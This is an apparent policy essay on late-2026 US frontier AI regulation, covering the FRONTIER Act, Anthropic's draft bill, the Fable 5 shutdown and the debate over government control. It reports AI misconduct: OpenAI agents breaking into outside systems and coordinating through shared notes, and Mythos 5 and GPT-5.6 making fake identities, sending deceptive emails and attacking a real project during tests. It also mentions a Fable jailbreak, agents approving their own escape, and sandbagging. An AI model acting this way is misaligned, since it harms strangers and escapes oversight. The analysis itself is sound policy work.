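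Critical incidents include stolen weights and "loss of control" of a model, but the bill doesn't define "loss of control". OpenAI's break-in looks like an example, though a company could argue that its agents were still pursuing the task it had set them. After the incident, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

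Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, hire an outside auditor every year, and send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that went a year without a framework could therefore owe up to $365 million, which partly addresses Mowshowitz's worry that million-dollar fines mean little to these companies.

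Very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would prescribe corrections and how it would keep up with new technology. The licensed organisation would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, including models used only inside the company.

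The verifier would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it delivered a report on March 1, the developer would have until March 15 to explain how it was correcting any problems. The verifier would then have a week to judge whether those corrections were adequate. The Under Secretary would receive the developer's response and the verifier's opinion by March 31. Officials could see the full report, and the public would get a redacted copy.

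Between reports, a verifier would have to give notice within seven days if an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, and tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours about an imminent catastrophic risk.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of a verifier that misrepresented its plan, lost its independence or used obsolete methods. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This exception would give verifiers a strong reason to put warnings in writing. It might also encourage them to protect themselves by listing many minor faults, which would make serious ones harder to notice.

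The bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would take the job, since one judgment could bankrupt them. But this leaves the loss of their licence as the main penalty, which is very small compared with the harm from a catastrophe.

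### Following a plan and having a good one

The annual audit in the FRONTIER Act would check whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its framework. A company with inadequate rules could still pass, as with the audits in the White House accord. The audit is still useful because companies do break their own rules, and an auditor can usually tell from records whether they have.

The licensed verifier would have the harder job of judging whether the framework, the company's management and its safeguards are good enough, which ARI found missing from earlier proposals. If a framework requires two employees to approve every copy of a model's weights, the auditor would check that each copy has two approvals, while the verifier would assess whether an AI agent could use two employees' accounts to approve its own escape.

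The bill is weaker on making developers fix the problems a verifier finds. A very large developer could be fined for failing to hire a verifier, denying the verifier access or misrepresenting its own response, but the list of finable violations doesn't include failing to make a recommended correction. The Under Secretary's rules would have to cover when corrective action is mandatory, so they might fill this gap. Congress could fill it more reliably by making persistent failure to correct a serious weakness a separate violation.

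### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Verifiers would judge adequacy against a single standard. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. In its simplest form, this means:

expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × damage

Suppose a model would bring $150 billion in benefits and has a 2% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes the bill's standard. A $2 billion safeguard that cut the chance of disaster to 0.2% would reduce the expected damage by $90 billion, to $10 billion, but the standard doesn't seem to require it because the model passes without it.

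American negligence law has a stricter test. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that people should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The developer would have to buy the safeguard under that test. Congress could require companies to meet both tests, so that they couldn't use a model's large benefits to excuse a danger they could cheaply reduce.

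The result also depends heavily on how verifiers value human lives. If they valued each life at $10 million, roughly what US agencies use when they assess safety rules, the deaths of 8 billion people would count as a loss of $80 quadrillion. A model with $1 trillion in benefits would pass only if its chance of causing human extinction was below 1 in 80,000. Nobody can currently measure the risk from a superintelligent system that precisely. If verifiers left extinction out because they couldn't estimate it, almost any commercially valuable model might pass.

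The bill adds benefits and risks together, regardless of who receives each. One argument for counting benefits is that a rule allowing no risk would prevent useful AI. The US Food and Drug Administration also counts benefits, approving medicines with dangerous side effects if they help patients enough. But patients usually take a medicine's risks in exchange for its benefits, whereas a frontier model could kill people who never used it.

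It also evaluates each model separately. If a company released 20 models, each with an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%, even if every model's benefits outweighed its own risk. Without shared requirements, two honest verifiers could also reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The Under Secretary could address some of these problems by setting minimum requirements for assessments, such as common values for deaths and a limit on total risk.

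### An emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines such a risk as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving certain dangers. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control.

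The Secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment and, in the most urgent cases, without warning the company. If the company received the order on June 1, it would have until June 11 to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The order would lapse by July 16 unless a final order replaced it. A final order would need a full written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding.

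A company could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The judges could overturn the order if it was arbitrary, unreasonable or otherwise unlawful, but they wouldn't decide the technical dispute from scratch. Filing the lawsuit wouldn't automatically suspend the order, and courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A mistaken order could therefore keep a safe model offline for more than six weeks. That harm is real but fairly small compared with the disasters in the bill's definition.

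Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. That is about 7% of daily revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, so the bill's penalty of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations would probably deter executives more. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs, so a company could not evade the order by renaming the model or using it to train a near-copy.

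The order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official tried another route, a company could ask the court to stop it. This would protect developers from improvised restrictions like those of June 2026 and give officials a public standard to meet. But it would leave the decision with one political appointee. If the Secretary wrongly decided that a model was safe, no other federal official could block it because of such a risk.

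A more serious problem for superintelligence is the requirement that the danger be imminent. Suppose a verifier finds that a company has no adequate way to control a model that is helping to build its successor, but can't show that a particular disaster is near. The Secretary might be unable to issue an order, and the bill gives nobody else the power to stop the work. Clear evidence of an imminent disaster might appear only when the model is already escaping. The bill needs an intermediate power, such as the power for the Under Secretary to pause internal deployment until the company corrects a serious weakness.

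### Anthropic's draft and the Senate bills

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill relies on outside evaluators and preempts some state laws, but *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) found it much weaker than the Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
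|---|---|---|
| Outside checkers | Commerce licenses the verifiers and can revoke their licences | Evaluators register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | The Secretary of Commerce issues an order | Commerce asks a federal court for an order |
| The court's role | Judges check whether the Secretary acted reasonably and lawfully | Judges decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators |
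| Later changes to standards | The Under Secretary can update the rules | Congress has to pass another law |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a model can stay offline while the parties argue, but under Anthropic's draft it would normally stay online until a judge acted. Federal judges can issue a temporary order within a day, but Commerce would first have to build a detailed case of its own. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model available.

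Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who said the bill represented the proposals in the company's June framework. This claim is only partly convincing, because although the framework did offer lawmakers the option of making the agency go to court, it also suggested that officials could rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random.

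Hashim and Mowshowitz both thought the draft reflected Anthropic's fear of arbitrary treatment by the government. Hashim also thought its provisions on company security, failed containment and automated AI research were better than the FRONTIER Act's. Lawmakers could add those provisions to the House bill without copying the court procedure. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws because it was "not precise enough".

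On September 29, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would require safety reviews. A single objection blocks such a request, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Companies signed the voluntary White House accord the same day. Warner said he would keep pushing for the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

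Senators were negotiating a separate bipartisan bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, allow the government to block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, so it could require the inexpensive safeguard that the FRONTIER Act's benefits test might not. But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

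None of the three bills had become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described AI bills as still in committee. Anthropic's text was still a draft, and Cruz's objection was still blocking Warner's bill. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

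### State laws could end before verification begins

The strongest objection to the FRONTIER Act is that it would immediately stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, while the federal duties would take effect gradually. The bill sets no expiry date for this preemption.

| Time after the bill becomes law | What happens |
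|---|---|
| Immediately | Preemption begins, and the Secretary can issue emergency orders |
| Within 180 days | The Under Secretary writes the rules for frameworks and verifiers, and opens a channel for incident reports |
| After one year | Existing large developers must have a framework, an auditor and a federal registration |
| Up to one year after a verifier with spare capacity gets its licence | Existing very large developers must hire a verifier |

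There is no deadline for granting the first licence. If granting it took 18 months, a company could wait another year before hiring a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until three years after the bill passed. For much of that time, California's rules on frameworks and incidents could be unenforceable, with no equivalent federal rules to replace them.

Some state duties might survive because of the bill's wording, which bars laws that impose "new substantive obligations". A developer in California could argue that SB 53 is invalid, and the state could reply that its existing obligations aren't new. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office supports the developer, since it lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A voluntary certificate like the one in the early version of SB 813 has a better chance of surviving, because it wouldn't impose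 any obligations.

Supporters want a single national standard instead of fifty. This is a weak argument for preempting incident deadlines, because a company that reports within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15 days. The argument is stronger for audits, where several states could demand different tests of the same model. State attorneys general could still choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations, though a federal lawsuit over the same violation would suspend the state's. States could also still apply general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI.

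These are reasons for a national standard once it works. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the proposal would have ended preemption after three years. Congress would then have had to decide whether the federal system worked well enough to extend it. Delaying preemption until verifiers had completed their first assessments would also close the gap at the start, but state and federal rules would overlap for a few years.

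### Who releases the model and who pays the verifier

Developers would still decide whether to release their models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's framework must explain how it makes that decision, but the developer doesn't need a certificate before release. If the evidence about a model is unclear, the developer can still release it, whereas under licensing it would have to wait.

Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, argues that the bill sets one public standard without writing a single testing method into law. Competing verifiers could improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved inadequate. This is more flexible than requiring every model to pass the same test. A verifier with access during development could also warn officials before a release, and the Secretary could stop the release the same day, though the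 government would have to show that the danger was imminent. For models that can help build their successors, it would be safer to require a favourable assessment before internal deployment as well as before release.

Verifiers would also have the same conflict of interest as company auditors, because each developer would hire its own verifier. Only a few companies are likely to be large enough to need one, so a verifier with three clients could lose a third of its business by being strict with one of them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer the least demanding audits at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act adds licences, conflict-of-interest rules and an annual report to Congress on the verifiers' independence, but none of these removes the incentive to be lenient.

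A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better solution. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe how they randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories polluted less.

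An assessment of catastrophic AI risk is harder to recheck than a measurement of chimney smoke, because two competent, honest verifiers may disagree. But the FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary demand an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. Congress could also have verifiers assigned at random and paid from a common fund, financed by the developers, without changing the rest of the system.

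## Direct government control and the case against it

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, but the Trump administration used existing powers to set up a voluntary review of new models, take two of Anthropic's models off the market for almost three weeks, and blacklist the company as a military supplier. Officials made these decisions themselves, without going through an industry body or licensed verifier.

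### The June order

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directing officials to design a classified test of how well AI models can hack computers and to set a threshold for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models qualify.

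Taking part is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which it selects with officials. The public would get the model later, and the order sets no limit on how much later. A draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

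The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, found no penalty for not taking part, though companies that don't might find it harder to win government contracts. For superintelligence, a bigger weakness is that the test measures only hacking, so it would not cover a model that hacked poorly but was very good at designing its own successor.

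CAISI lost influence under the new arrangement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it had signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June, officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

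### The secret framework

The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete but wouldn't reveal what was in it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that, according to an official, the White House didn't have to broadcast something just because it was unclassified. The next day officials went through the framework with a group of companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the officials had no plans to publish it.

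Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready to launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, and the developer's employees may have limited access. Open-weight models seem to be exempt, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reported that the national cyber director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce were leading the work together, with no single agency in charge.

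The White House would not publicly release its framework for evaluating AI models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026). In September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They included the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, which seldom agree about regulation. The 28 groups warned in their letter that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could encourage regulatory capture and disadvantage smaller labs (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

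The letter accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential. A developer could train a model to do badly on a published hacking test, and a published threshold would reveal to foreign spies what the NSA considers dangerous. Neither reason justifies hiding a deadline, the name of the official who decides, or the procedure for an appeal. The White House still hadn't released the framework by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers.

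### Fable 5, from release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The public could use Fable, which had strong safeguards against such uses. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and no tester had found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that worked broadly.

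Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower jailbreak. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, contrasts this with Anthropic's view that the jailbreak revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

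At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either of two Anthropic models, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by midnight it had switched off both models for everyone.

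Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The letter didn't explain how Fable would help them. Anthropic later tested the technique on other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If the tests were sound, foreign spies lost very little when Fable went offline.

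The government lifted the ban in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. It wrote that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown.

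OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. On June 26 it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then released the model widely on July 9, after officials had approved. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review was by then voluntary in name only. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, largely confirmed this in July when he told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route, S&P Global (2026) reported.

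It is uncertain whether those tools are legal. Export law restricts sending technology abroad or releasing it to a foreigner in the United States. Someone who asks Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this counts as releasing the technology. Commerce could reply that competitors can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. But the rules for foreigners in the United States don't treat handing over the version of a program that computers run as an export, even though people can work out the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, which left little time for a court to settle the question.

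### The Pentagon blacklist

Anthropic was already fighting the government over a military contract. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use AI models "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. In early March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models in government work (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Such designations exist mainly to keep out suppliers that a hostile country might use for spying or sabotage.

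Two courts then ruled in opposite ways on two versions of the designation, made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

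The government's argument about dependence is reasonable, because an army that plans its operations with a model needs to know that the supplier won't change or withdraw it during a war. This matters more as models take over more of the work. But the military could have avoided that dependence by buying from another supplier. The government also weakened its case in June, when Lutnick allowed trusted organisations, including government agencies, to use Mythos.

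| Action | Who made the rule | Who checked | What officials could stop | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | Several agencies, in private | Officials from several agencies | Nothing, formally | None, formally |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department, by letter | The Commerce Department | Use by foreigners, and in practice by everyone | Civil and criminal penalties |
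| Supply-chain designation | The Pentagon, under broad laws | The Pentagon | Use in military work | Lost contracts |

### What officials know

Some critics of these actions think the government should never have the power to stop a model. Others would accept that power under published rules but object to how officials used it in 2026. A complaint such as officials' ignorance can support either position, but it needs much stronger evidence to justify denying the government the power altogether.

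The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* argued in June 2026 that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a powerful model approved. The Fable case supports this. Officials helped test the safeguards, allowed the launch, and intervened three days later because of a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's business partners. If they had decided in advance how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a withdrawal, they could have compared the report with that standard.

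Government testers can still learn important things about AI systems. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the programming site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute later replayed the case in which Mythos had attacked a real software project. It reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make an attack less likely, which is useful information for a developer deciding whether to trust Mythos with internet access.

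The institute had also given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, so a government test put strangers at risk much as the companies' own tests had. Public testers can cause accidents despite their expertise, so they need containment rules and incident reports as much as OpenAI does.

Hiring is a more basic problem. The June order expanded a federal recruitment route for cybersecurity specialists, but government pay is far below what AI companies offer. Kessler's bureau asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, which would cover the 300 engineers at $1 million each that Thomas wants for an industry regulator. But Congress would also have to change the pay rules, as it already has for bank supervisors.

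Anthropic's offer of computing power would also help, but a tester that relies on a company's chips may hesitate to anger it. A levy on all frontier developers would pay for the same chips without that problem.

### Speed

The Fable case is poor evidence that governments act slowly, since Commerce stopped the model within hours of sending its letter. It could move so fast because this kind of letter takes effect without public consultation, and Kessler told Congress that the letter didn't require the review by other departments that a licence application gets. Consultation and review might have revealed that the ban would lock out Anthropic's own foreign engineers, some of whom could have helped fix the problem.

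Undoing the order took 18 days, which is short for a government but long for customers who had built Fable into their work. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after the model was in use. A review before release would have been slower for Anthropic but much less disruptive for everyone else.

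A 30-day review also wouldn't fall far behind the technology. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the newest models at the end of the review would handle tasks about 19% longer than those at the start. In an emergency, an agency could issue a temporary order within a day and justify it afterwards, as under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. The speed of AI progress is therefore a good reason to reject year-long approvals, but not to deny officials all power to stop a model.

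### Favouritism and retaliation

Anthropic had reason to think the government was treating it unfairly. Sacks had publicly accused the company of being "woke" and of pursuing regulatory capture. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose them on other models with similar hacking abilities. But officials also held back GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had signed a contract with the Pentagon, and they restored Fable fairly quickly. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that strongly criticises the administration, accepts that the restrictions may have been legitimate.

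The evidence doesn't settle whether the motive was security, revenge or both. Published criteria would help, because outsiders could check whether officials had treated two similar models alike, and a judge could compare the decision with the criteria. Five Democratic senators asked the White House in the summer for the standards it used to evaluate models, but the September accord between Trump and six companies didn't include any.

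The Center also imagines an administration naming the Republican Party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democrats the same status. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under the secret framework voters might never find out if it did. The Center wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts, and possibly a way for Congress to override a restriction.

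Courts offer slow protection. The Pentagon designated Anthropic in March, and the first of the two rulings came in August. At the same rate of progress, the length of tasks that models can complete would have more than doubled in that time. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security. An independent technical panel that had to review each restriction within two weeks could catch obvious mistakes sooner.

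The James Madison Institute objects more broadly that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a political tool, whatever its founders intended. It prefers voluntary tests by CAISI. But a choke point already exists, and Commerce has used it without any new law. Just Security predicted that courts would quickly stop a permit scheme with no basis in statute. However, Anthropic complied at once and OpenAI agreed to wait, so the informal version worked without a court's approval. If Congress does nothing, this power will remain, with almost no limits.

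### A state with a superintelligence

A government that could stop dangerous models might also want to use them. Someone who tries to seize power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI could replace those people. This concern would be greater under nationalization, because the state would own the systems, but it also applies to a government that only has early access.

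The June order doesn't adequately separate judging models from using them. The NSA decides which models are dangerously good at hacking, but it also has a use for those models because it breaks into foreign computers as part of its work. The order provides for conditions on how the government may use a model during the review, but nobody outside the process can read them. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to handle oversight, partly because Congress and the public could question it more easily.

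A law could let officials test and stop a model but not use it for anything else. Testers would keep the model on isolated computers, delete their copy afterwards, and record every use for an inspector outside the agency. A separate law could limit what the government does with the AI it buys. "Any lawful purpose" is a weak limit on surveillance, because American agencies can legally buy large amounts of personal data without a warrant, and a capable model could combine it into a detailed record of someone's life.

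Anthropic tried to set such limits by contract. Many people who distrust the government will prefer Anthropic's restrictions to the Pentagon's terms, but a private company could drop its restrictions next year or sell to a worse customer. Leaving superintelligence to companies also doesn't remove the danger that someone will abuse it. A chief executive has no army or police force, but a superintelligent system might make an army less necessary, and voters can't remove a chief executive. The fear of concentrated power is therefore a much stronger reason to divide control between several institutions than to keep the government out.

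### Competition with China

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releasing and exporting American models could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the Fable ban would lead Chinese-born researchers to leave American labs. Dean Ball pointed out that the same administration favoured exporting advanced AI chips to China while it kept the British from using America's best models.

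These are strong objections to a sudden ban on all foreigners. They apply less to a predictable review of every frontier model, since foreign customers and employees would know the rules in advance. How much such a review helped China would depend on what the developer could do with the model during the review. Suppose a company builds three models a year and each spends 30 days under review. If its researchers can keep using the models, the company loses some sales but its research continues. If they can't, they go without its newest model for 90 days, about a quarter of the year. The reported limits on employee access could therefore matter more to the race with China than the delay to public release.

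However, limits on internal use are also among the rules most likely to prevent an accident with a self-improving system. This conflict can't be removed entirely, but a government could reduce it by restricting only the riskiest internal uses, such as letting a model start training runs without approval, and by requiring better protection for model weights. If Chinese spies stole the weights of the best American model, China would also benefit from how quickly it was built.

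Chinese developers also face state control. Since 2023, China has required security assessments for many public AI services, mostly to control political content. American companies therefore aren't racing against an unregulated rival, though these rules don't show that China would accept limits on dangerous capabilities. Competition with China is a much stronger argument against a long halt by the United States alone than against a month of testing.

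### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a deeper objection to government control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change the world roughly as electricity did, with large effects that take decades. They reject the idea that AI will soon become a separate superintelligent species.

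"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing AI methods, building products from them, and getting people to adopt those products. Rapid progress in methods doesn't guarantee rapid adoption. Factory owners took around forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals and power companies will be slower still with AI because mistakes there are dangerous. Where mistakes are dangerous, as with self-driving cars, AI also can't learn by failing repeatedly in the real world.

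"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes a system's abilities from its power, meaning what it can change in the world. A company can limit a very capable system's permissions, monitor what it does and install automatic cut-offs, much as engineers control other complex machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work.

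They therefore prefer resilience to control. Trying to keep powerful models in a few trusted hands, which they call nonproliferation, would require intrusive enforcement and concentrate power, and it could fail completely after a single leak. Resilience means preparing society to withstand misuse and accidents wherever they come from. For example, a model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but an email filter can check who sent the message and where its links lead.

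The Fable dispute fits this argument. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day but which is also a useful first step for an attacker. Other models could do the same. The least controversial parts of Trump's order were also resilience measures. They set up a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws and helped rural hospitals and small banks get defensive tools.

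R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that export controls work only where physical choke points exist, and that software has none. This is true of models anyone can download, but not of Fable, which ran on servers under Anthropic's control and went offline worldwide in one evening. Governments can control hosted models fairly easily, at least until someone steals or publishes an equivalent.

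The July break-ins are harder to fit into the theory. OpenAI's agents entered other companies' computers during testing, before any customer had adopted the model, so slow adoption offered no protection. OpenAI's researchers later traced the episode to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving one another notes in an internal software repository. The notes grew into something like a message board, where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work. Narayanan and Kapoor could plausibly reply that better permissions and monitoring would have stopped this. But OpenAI had strong reasons to use such controls and still failed to prevent the break-ins.

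AI companies are also unusually quick to adopt their own products. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's new code by May. Recursive self-improvement would happen inside a few laboratories, so the slow adoption by hospitals and factories that Narayanan and Kapoor describe can't delay it. However, METR found that parts of model training still depend on people, and these may remain a bottleneck for a long time, as Narayanan and Kapoor's theory would predict.

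Temporary control can make resilience more effective. The 30-day period in the June order could give defenders a head start on every developer's models, as Anthropic's limited release did with Mythos Preview. Defenders can fix many flaws in a month, though they probably can't update every hospital computer.

The main question is whether society would survive its first serious failure. Resilience works for a bank that can restore its records after an attack, but it offers much less against a system that permanently escapes human control. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that danger too speculative to justify drastic policies, which they think would make things worse if AI is a normal technology. But they support reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and collecting better evidence, so their thesis leaves a large role for government. It counts against routine licensing, but much less against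 a temporary emergency power if officials must publish their criteria before using it and defend its use in court.

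## International control, prohibition and state ownership

An American emergency power, even if it were published and reviewed by a court, would reach only the companies and chips under American control. A developer that disliked the rules could open a subsidiary and rent a data centre abroad. This would be slow for a frontier developer, because it needs tens of thousands of scarce chips and the US government can restrict their export. A bigger limit on national rules is that foreign competitors don't have to follow them.

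Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese ones and stop for a year to fix a safety problem. If the Chinese companies carry on at the same pace, they catch up after nine months and are three months ahead when the Americans resume. After a six-month halt, the Americans would still lead. National law is therefore enough for a 30-day review, and probably for a 90-day emergency order, but a halt longer than the country's lead, which is hard to measure, needs some agreement with its rivals.

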